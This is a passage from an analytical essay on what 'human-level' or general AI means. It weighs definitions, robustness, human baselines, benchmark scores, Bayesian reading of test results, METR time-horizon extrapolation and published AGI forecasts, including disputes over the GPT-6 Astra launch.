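2. We recognise it in others from what they do, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same behaviour should count for as much in a machine as in a person.
4. Current language models show broad and deep ability, often more than we ask of an individual.
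5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give a longer version of their reply in *Nature*:

1. General intelligence is flexible, reliable competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations.
2. High test scores don't establish this competence, because developers can train for the tests and performance may drop when conditions change only slightly.
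3. Evidence from real use suggests that current models lack it.
4. Current models therefore do not have general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues support their first premise with history, citing Legg and Hutter, as well as Hendrycks and colleagues, as putting robustness at the centre of the idea. This overstates what the two definitions require. Legg and Hutter's formula lets an agent compensate for failures, and Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities don't include robustness. Marcus's own 2022 definition is a better precedent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it as requiring "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

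Some of the support for their third premise is also weak. They cite 2023 studies of how much human work AI could do, and an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. These figures predate the models in dispute, and the productivity estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on how intelligent it is. The low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 and the two rejected research papers are more direct evidence.

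Neither side denies that both models and people make mistakes. They disagree about Chen and colleagues' third premise, that the same behaviour should count as much in a machine as in a person.

We credit a person with general intelligence on little evidence because people who do well at hard tasks nearly always have ordinary skills too. GPT-4's results on GAIA showed that we can't assume this of a language model, so asking for more evidence from a machine isn't necessarily biased. The philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly writes in a comment on Daily Nous that a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully if she knows that people have been making convincing imitations.

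In the modest version of this objection, behaviour is good evidence, but a few exams don't provide enough of it. The objection would no longer apply if a model did as well as people in further tests with reworded tasks, repeated runs and unfamiliar work.

Maudlin himself holds a stronger view, that a machine could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He imagines one that looks up its replies in an enormous table, which lists a good reply to every possible message. If he is right, robustness can't settle the question, because the table would include a good reply to every rewording. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the essay's conclusion to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of.

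Quattrociocchi and colleagues use both versions. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, as when pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen. But their best evidence concerns behaviour. In one experiment, language models and people judged how reliable various news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back and the models gave confident answers. Matching verdicts can therefore hide a difference in how well a judge handles uncertainty. The researchers found this difference by looking at what the models wrote, so the experiment supports a demand for broader testing better than it supports the claim that no test could be enough.

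### Can a jagged system be general?

Researchers call a system jagged if it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Jaggedness concerns breadth and is separate from robustness in the strict sense. For example, a system could be excellent at algebra and hopeless at reading clocks, however anyone phrases the questions.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that jagged systems have been general for years. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this account, a system can be general and bad at nearly everything, so generality alone doesn't make it human-level.

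Chen and colleagues need more than this, since they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They argue that some human abilities are inessential, just as an octopus's independent control of eight arms is inessential to us. In another comment on the essay, Daniel Story objects that they change the standard partway through, first defining general intelligence by what people can do and then dismissing the tasks that need a body as "an anthropocentric bias". If anyone may drop the tasks that machines fail, the definition can no longer be used to test whether a machine has general intelligence.

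"Almost all" also depends on how we count tasks. If reading a clock is one task in ten thousand, a system that can't do it still does almost everything. Noticing one's own mistakes is also a single item on that list, but a system that can't do it will do badly at thousands of others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of dependence when they compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. A system can have general ability despite a gap in an isolated skill, but perhaps not despite a gap in a skill that most long tasks depend on.

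Amnesia is a hard case for both sides. Another commenter, David Duffy, compares language models to people with neurological conditions that prevent them from forming memories, and doesn't think such conditions rule out general intelligence. That seems right, since a person with severe amnesia can reason, converse and solve new problems. But she would find most jobs impossible without constant help, and nobody would use her memory as the standard for a human level of memory. A language model may likewise have general intelligence but lack some of what we ordinarily expect of an adult.

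### Grades instead of a threshold

Morris and colleagues, in their paper "Levels of AGI" (2023), avoid a single yes or no by grading systems on performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the upper levels of performance:

- Competent: as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: the 99th percentile
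- Superhuman: better than everyone

A system can hold one of these grades in general or only in a narrow field, as the Go program AlphaGo does at the "Virtuoso" level. A "Competent" general AI has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. The same summary puts the systems of around 2024 one level lower, at "Emerging".

"Most tasks" allows for very uneven performance. A system could match the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks, fail badly at the other 40% and still arguably qualify. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that Morris and colleagues grade performance finely but treat generality as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

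Even with two graded scales, it isn't clear where to put an inconsistent system. Suppose a translation program produces expert work on half its runs and nonsense on the other half. The expert work would earn a high grade and the nonsense none, and an average would describe neither. To grade the program, evaluators would have to decide how many runs must reach the standard, which amounts to adding a third scale for reliability.

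OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The word "autonomous" makes this definition demanding, because a system that needs someone to check each result isn't working autonomously. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that could earn $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A profit target would require only as much robustness as customers are willing to pay for.

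| Definition | Can a system with large gaps qualify? | Robustness implied |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | There is no threshold, but it can score highly | Adds to the score, with no minimum |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Enough to do each task in any form the graders try |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | About as many errors as people are allowed |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Yes, if the gaps are in a minority of tasks | Depends on how evaluators treat repeated runs |
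| OpenAI's charter | Yes, outside most paid work | Enough to work without supervision |
| Marcus | Probably not | At least as reliable as people |
| ARC Prize | No, it must be able to learn any skill a person can | Enough to learn each skill as efficiently as people |

The robustness column contains some of my inferences, since most of these definitions don't mention it.

### How robust are people?

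Several of these definitions compare machines with people, so applying them requires knowing how well people perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. Tests that do include people often measure quite different things.

ARC-AGI-3 has one of the more careful human studies. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants had no instructions or special training and got one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants, fewer than the paper does.

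ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. Many games had six or more finishers, but a game could qualify even if most people failed it. If each player had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, it would still have a 62% chance of qualifying. "Solvable by humans" therefore describes what the best players in a small group can do, not what a typical player can do.

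The efficiency baseline also leaves out people who got stuck, because it is the median among those who finished the level. On hard final levels, it may be based on only two or three players.

The scoring formula explains how people can solve every game even though OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only about 48% on the public ones. Later levels carry more weight, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores 40%. A player who finishes every level but takes 44% more actions than the baseline scores 48%, because the formula squares the ratio of baseline actions to the player's actions.

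GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is well below human level if the human score is taken as 100%, but above it if the human score is taken as 48%. The comparison with 48% is only rough, because Astra's games were private and the 48% is an estimate for public ones. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's best score was 99.9%, far above 48% and just short of 100%.

The human study also filtered out some poor performance. Ten players for each of the 414 candidate games would make 4,140 plays, but the paper records 2,893 attempts. Part of the gap probably comes from the foundation's rule that an attempt must last more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes, which excludes people who gave up quickly. The foundation also removed sessions in which people rushed through the games or abandoned hard ones for easy ones. This was reasonable, because these players seemed to have misunderstood how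 the payments worked, but evaluators normally count it as a failure when an AI misunderstands its instructions.

*H-ARC* (2024), a study of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, shows how far an average person can be from the best of a group. It gives separate results for the training puzzles and the harder evaluation puzzles.

| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
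| Average person, up to three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Solved by at least one person within three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

An AI that solved 80% of the evaluation puzzles would score well above the average person and well below the group as a whole. Because some participants dropped out, the 64.2% average could be anywhere from about 56% to 69%. The bottom row is the human equivalent of pass@k, since it counts a puzzle as solved if anyone solved it. A fair comparison would match that row with an AI's best result over many tries, and the average person with the AI's average.

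Even a single paper may compare a system with several kinds of people. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness for visual games and puzzles, compares its results with first-time players on ARC-AGI-3, the median of 106 people recruited online for another set of games, and, on a third test, 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Calling the system "human-level" would mean something different on each test.

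None of these figures shows how consistent people are. Each ARC-AGI-3 player had one attempt at each game, and GAIA's checkers answered each question once. Repeating a game wouldn't help much, because the player would remember it. Legg and Hutter point out that standard intelligence tests give people stable scores over time. But a person's total can stay about the same even when her answers to individual questions change. Someone with an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right would usually score between 76 and 84, even if she got different questions wrong each time.

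To learn whether an AI is as robust as a person, researchers would have to test people the same way they test the AI. They could reword a question and ask it again weeks later, or change the layout of a form, and count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. They could also test people at the end of a working day, since a rested volunteer in a 90-minute session probably makes fewer mistakes than a tired employee. Chen and colleagues are right that people have false memories and biases, but without such measurements, these flaws don't show that people are as unreliable as current models.

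Comparing an AI with one person may be misleading. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that human intelligence is mainly social and collective. This matters for robustness because organisations can get dependable results by combining the work of people who each make mistakes. If two clerks check the same documents and each independently misses 8% of the errors, both will miss only 0.64%. Two copies of the same model are more likely to make the same mistake, so a second copy may catch far fewer of the errors the first one missed. An AI with one clerk's error rate therefore might not be able to replace two clerks.

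### Robust enough for what?

People use the term "human-level" to make decisions, so one proposal is that the decision should determine how robust an AI must be to count. The required robustness would then vary a great deal from one decision to another.

An AI that replaces a worker without supervision needs the most robustness, because nobody checks its work. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm the errors do and how often the person it replaces would have made them.

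An assistant needs much less robustness if its user can check its work. Given the working and reviewing times in GDPval, GPT-5 would save experts time once it succeeded on more than about 28% of tasks, even if they redid every failed task from scratch. If checking were faster, a lower success rate would be enough. But an assistant that makes mistakes its user can't spot may be worse than no assistant.

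Occasional success may be enough for deliberate misuse. An attacker whose AI succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60. This matters less if a failed attempt alerts the victim or if each attempt is expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly list some dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI, including one that could carry out major cyberattacks and one that could create a pandemic. They say these might arrive before AGI. A lack of robustness makes accidents more likely, however, since an unreliable agent with access to a company's database can do damage by mistake.

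On this proposal, the same system could be robust enough to assist an accountant but not to replace her, and already capable enough to help a criminal. Labelling it simply "human-level" or "not human-level" would be wrong for at least one of these uses.

A critic could object that this abandons the concept of "human-level" instead of explaining it. If every purpose has its own threshold, developers can pick one that their system meets. AGI also needs a single meaning in laws and contracts. And "human-level" seems to describe the system itself, not what someone wants to use it for.

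A defender could answer that a standard can vary without making the property itself vague. Opticians measure everyone's eyesight the same way, although a pilot may need better eyesight than a driver. Evaluators could likewise publish a system's breadth, robustness and consistency next to those of a named group of people, and let each user set a minimum. Developers would then find it harder to choose a convenient threshold, because everyone could see the other results.

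The analogy is imperfect, since eyesight is closer to a single scale. An AI system can be better than people on one measure and worse on another, and which matters more depends on the purpose. The critic is therefore right that the proposal gives up a single ranking. Some researchers would accept that loss. Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, as calling the human level "an arbitrary point", and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues against making AGI the field's main goal.

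But people will probably go on calling AI systems "human-level" without saying for what purpose. Someone who hears that a new colleague is competent assumes that the colleague can follow a reworded instruction, work consistently from day to day and say when they are lost. If people assume the same about an AI described as "human-level", a system that fails to meet those expectations doesn't deserve the label, even if it wins medals in mathematics. "Generally intelligent" is a weaker claim, and Chen and colleagues may be right to apply it to systems that are still far less dependable than people.

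## What should count as evidence that AGI is near?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

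Brockman's claim is vaguer than it sounds. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's report that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described AGI as at best a poorly defined term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI does not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI.

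### What the claims rested on

Brockman gave two reasons, both quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. He said that OpenAI's models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for 100 years, and that people could also use them to speed up the economy and help with their own lives. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes one of the mathematical results. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. To illustrate everyday usefulness, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court.

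Huang pointed to the pace of OpenAI's progress over four years and to the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used in training, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. The amount of hardware reflects Astra's cost but doesn't show what it can do. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* suggests that he may be trying to sell more hardware. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it means his claim adds little evidence beyond the test results.

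Huang had also claimed earlier in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, using a definition that is much easier to meet. R&D World reports that his definition included an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, ranging from the Turing test to Nilsson's employment test, which checks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. For the Turing test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests.

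The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

OpenAI's table lists Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, as a partial score on the tasks that run offline. The AGI Society and Business Standard both give the figure as Astra's result, so it can be mistaken for the share of tasks Astra completed. That share may be far lower, since Claude Opus 4.8's partial score on the full test was more than twice the share of tasks it completed. In the same table, Astra scores 61.2 on a broad index of abilities, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, so even if such scores show that AGI has arrived, they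 don't show that Astra was the model that achieved it.

### Replies from ARC Prize and others

The ARC Prize Foundation did not agree with Brockman, even though Astra had just scored 62.7% or 99.9% on its benchmark, depending on the harness. It called the result a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

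Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up well before Astra. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning a new video game within hours and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This is a better answer than a bare denial because Marcus has specified what result would count against his view.

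Others took positions in between. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester judged that Astra met the definition of AGI Forrester had published 13 months earlier, but that it was barely competent. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, assessed a later Anthropic model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and he concluded that the model "almost" met this standard.

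Mollick's trials were more varied than most benchmarks. Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard with no public instructions into a games console and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to find construction projects for sales representatives. These results are impressive, but Mollick chose the tasks himself and gave no human baseline, and a few demonstrations can't show how often the model would fail.

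### How much should one test change our minds?

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far a test result should move someone's opinion. It starts with a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the result. The person then raises or lowers that probability depending on how much more or less likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, meaning within a few years. A leading system then takes a test like GAIA. If AGI is near, the system has a 95% chance of passing. If AGI is not near, it still has a 70% chance. These numbers are invented.

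In 1,000 imaginary cases, AGI would be near in 200. The system would pass in 190 of those 200 and in 560 of the other 800. AGI would therefore be near in 190 of the 750 cases with a pass, or about 25%, and in only 10 of the 250 cases with a failure, or 4%.

A pass raises the probability by five points, and a failure lowers it by 16. Mialon and colleagues reasoned similarly, treating robustness on ordinary questions as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. If nearly every system on the way to AGI could pass a test, a failure is evidence against AGI being near, but a pass is only weak evidence for it if many other systems could pass too.

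Now suppose a bad harness or broken tool makes any system fail 30% of the time, whatever its ability. AGI would be near in 67 of the 475 failures, so a failure lowers the probability that AGI is near only to 14%. A pass still raises it to 25%, because the fault removes the same share of passes whether or not AGI is near.

A harder test, which few systems would pass unless AGI were near, reverses the pattern (third row of this table). The fourth row adds a 20% chance that leaked answers let a system pass regardless of its ability.

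| Invented test | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance of a pass if it is not | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
| Easy test, faulty setup | 66.5% | 49% | 25% | 14% |
| Hard test | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Hard test, leaked answers | 68% | 28% | 38% | 10% |

Faulty setups mostly weaken the evidence from failures, so an evaluator who reports a failure should put the most effort into checking the test harness. An evaluator who reports a pass should look hardest for leaked answers and special preparation, because leaks mostly weaken the evidence from passes.

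Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but often weaker than people assume. Passing five independent easy tests would raise the probability from 20% to about 54%. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the second pass is partly predictable from the first. A table of 30 high scores may contain only a few independent pieces of evidence. A different kind of test, such as rewording the questions or running a task 20 times, could add more evidence than another exam.

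The calculation can't settle the dispute, because people disagree about the numbers that go into it. Brockman presumably thinks that a system far from AGI would be very unlikely to improve a famous bound on prime numbers. Marcus, who calls language models "deeply flawed imitators", would expect such a system to produce some spectacular results. The same proof should then raise Brockman's confidence that AGI is near by a lot and Marcus's by very little, even if both reason correctly.

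### The record of arguments from failure

People have often taken a score near zero as a sign that AGI is far away. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz pointed to GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. ARC Prize published its analysis of those scores, and about four months later it published Astra's.

Several other benchmarks have gone the same way.

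| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Level 3 | 0% (November 2023) | 90% (June 2026) | 31 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 95% (September 2026) | 17 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 5 months |

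FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch corrected many of the problems in June 2026, so the two Tier 4 scores come from slightly different sets. OpenAI itself reported the later scores for ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. Neither the corrections nor the self-reporting could explain a rise from 5% to more than 90%.

These failures revealed a lot about the systems of the time but were very weak evidence of how long the weakness would last. The invented example hides this distinction because it assumes that a system would almost certainly pass by the time AGI was near. Current systems might well fail even if AGI were four or five years away. If the chance of failure is 60% when AGI is near and 75% when it isn't, a failure lowers the probability that AGI is near only from 20% to 17%.

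The way people build benchmarks also makes early failures likely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its puzzles as hard for AI and easy for humans. The ARC Prize Foundation looks for such tasks, so a low first score partly reflects how it selects them. Failure to find any more would be more surprising and more informative. Chollet proposed this as a sign of AGI in 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on ARC-AGI-1.

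However, the table includes only benchmarks that AI systems have beaten. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, could point to driving and household robots as problems that have lasted much longer. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

OpenAI's launch figures allow a rough comparison of Astra's progress over GPT-5.6 Sol on different kinds of work. The last column shows how much of the gap between Sol's score and 100% was closed by Astra. Both ARC-AGI-3 scores use the Standard harness.

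| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% | 60% |
| AutomationBench (multi-step workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks, partial score) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 53.6% | 59.3% | 12% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

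Astra improved most on mathematics and unfamiliar games and less on tests that resemble office work, though AutomationBench is partly an exception because the score more than doubled. Faulty tasks might make some of the remaining gaps impossible to close, and small differences may be noise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed GPT-5.6 Sol's FrontierMath score from 83% to 80.5% and back within about a day of the launch. A change of that size would barely affect the order of the table.

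When critics have said that models can't do a task, a model has usually been able to do it within a year or two, but the claim that models can't do it dependably has held up better so far.

### The record of arguments from success

The opposite mistake is to expect too much from a success. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, tell jokes, play office politics and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Language models can now do the first two, but greasing an unfamiliar car is still hard for robots.

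According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people for decades regarded the Turing test as nearly impossible and as a strong indicator of AGI. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but a year later, better models still left most tasks on OSWorld 2.0 unfinished. GPT-4's bar exam result likewise didn't mean it could replace a lawyer, and models that passed software tests wrote many changes that maintainers would not have merged.

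Most jobs contain many tasks, and automating most of them doesn't automate the job. According to R&D World, Brockman said in early 2026 that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. If all the tasks take equally long and the AI's share takes none of the person's time, the person finishes 1.25 times as fast as before at 20% and five times as fast at 80%. That would be an enormous change, but someone still has to do the last fifth. If checking each of the AI's tasks takes a quarter of the time the person used to spend doing it, the speedup at 80% falls from five times to 2.5.

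Slow automation is weak evidence against capability, though, because companies need time to change their procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and connect an AI system to old software. If a model had become able to do most office work in September 2026, employment figures for that year might barely have changed. A lack of automation becomes stronger evidence only after firms have had the time and a good reason to adopt the system.

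A dispute in November 2026 shows how much the evidence for AGI depends on the kind of success. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since the nineteenth century. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, declared that superintelligence had arrived, although El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post gave no specific evidence. LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" if it still couldn't drive a car everywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours.

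If the proof is correct, it is extraordinary evidence of capability. But a mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and publish the hundredth, because other mathematicians can check it before anyone relies on it. A car can't take back a failed turn, so a driving system has to succeed nearly every time. This is the difference between pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. A system could be superhuman at research mathematics and still be unsafe at driving.

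LeCun's comparison has weaknesses too. One person replied that the teenager had already had 17 years of training, which is fair, since most of what a new driver knows about roads, objects and people comes from earlier life. The "level 5" driving LeCun mentioned means driving without human help in all conditions, a standard many human drivers would not meet on an icy mountain road at night. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, so the automation of driving has been slow and partial, but it has not failed.

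### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Measuring how fast systems are improving is one way to avoid relying on a single pass or failure. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least eight doublings in 38 months, or one every 4.7 months at the slowest. *Time Horizon 1.1* found a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. More recent estimates by other groups are close to four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

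To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a target and counts the doublings needed to reach it. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. At four months each, seven doublings would take 28 months, from May 2026 to September 2028.

The choice of success rate can matter as much as the doubling time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, and extending METR's curve gave a rough 99% horizon of four minutes. If the gaps between these horizons stay the same, models would reach one-year tasks at these dates:

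| Required success rate | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | early 2028 | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |
| 80% | summer 2028 | mid-2029 | spring 2031 |
| 99% | late 2029 | spring 2031 | spring 2034 |

These dates illustrate the method and are not forecasts. The bottom row is especially uncertain. Still, the table shows that two people can accept the same trend and disagree by six years. Even requiring a very high success rate delays the date by only a few years, as long as progress stays exponential and reliability improves at the same pace.

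Exponential progress also makes some measurement errors less important. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent AI systems by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress. An error in the doubling time matters far more because it applies to every doubling that follows.

The most serious practical problem is the 16-hour ceiling of METR's current tasks. When a model solves nearly all of them, a handful of failures determine where its success curve crosses 50%. METR can write longer tasks, but someone has to measure how long they take people to complete. Timing a skilled person on a one-year task even once would take a year, so several generations of models could be released before the measurement is finished.

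Nor does a horizon measured mostly on software carry over to other work, as the results on OSWorld 2.0 showed.

Marcus makes a more basic objection by comparing the improvement of models with scale to Moore's law, the long trend towards faster chips, which was only an observation and came to an end. He cited GPT-5, which he called "just okay", as evidence that progress was already fading. The scores of later models have weakened that example, but his general point stands, because a trend line doesn't show what would stop it. A shortage of money, electricity or good training tasks could end the trend without any warning in the earlier data.

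### Different forecasts of different events

Published forecasts for AGI range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters have different ideas about progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* mentions two questions about AGI on Metaculus, a website where people enter and update forecasts. One is about "weakly general AI", which requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on a test of pronouns with ambiguous meanings, beat about three quarters of students on the maths part of the SAT and explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge. At the end of July 2026, the median forecast for this was August 2028.

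The site's other question is about the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car with a robot, score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test and write correct programs for interview questions. The median forecast was October 2032.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires an AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 2047.

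| Forecast | Robustness and breadth required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One success on each of four rather different tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Resisting hostile judges for two hours, a minimum in every subject and a physical task | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than very good professionals in every desk occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

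The institute's dates are even further away than they look, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that assumption is roughly a 40% chance overall. A date on Metaculus is supposed to mark a 50% chance.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts a narrower event. Its "automated coder" is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Such an AI would need very little breadth, but it would have to be very dependable because no coders would be left to repair the code. The group also assumes fast progress, estimating in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. A company could have an automated coder years before an AI met the institute's definition.

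The two Metaculus questions provide the best evidence of how far the definitions explain the dates, because they attract similar numbers of people on the same site. The stricter question has a date four years later. Some of that gap must be due to the robot requirement, so stricter demands for robustness in mental work probably account for less than four years.

The 18-year gap between Metaculus (2032) and the institute (2050) is much harder to explain. The institute requires no robot, which should make its event easier, but it requires success in every desk occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one. Its recruited panel may also expect slower progress than the volunteers on a forecasting site do. Separating the two effects would require giving the same people both definitions. The definitions probably explain several years of the gap, and different beliefs about progress explain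 the rest.

Each of these forecasts predates Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Fast benchmark progress should move the forecast date for the weaker Metaculus event forward most, because that event consists of passing benchmarks. It should move the institute's date forward less, for the same reasons that GAIA and the bar exam proved poor guides to performance at work.

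### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

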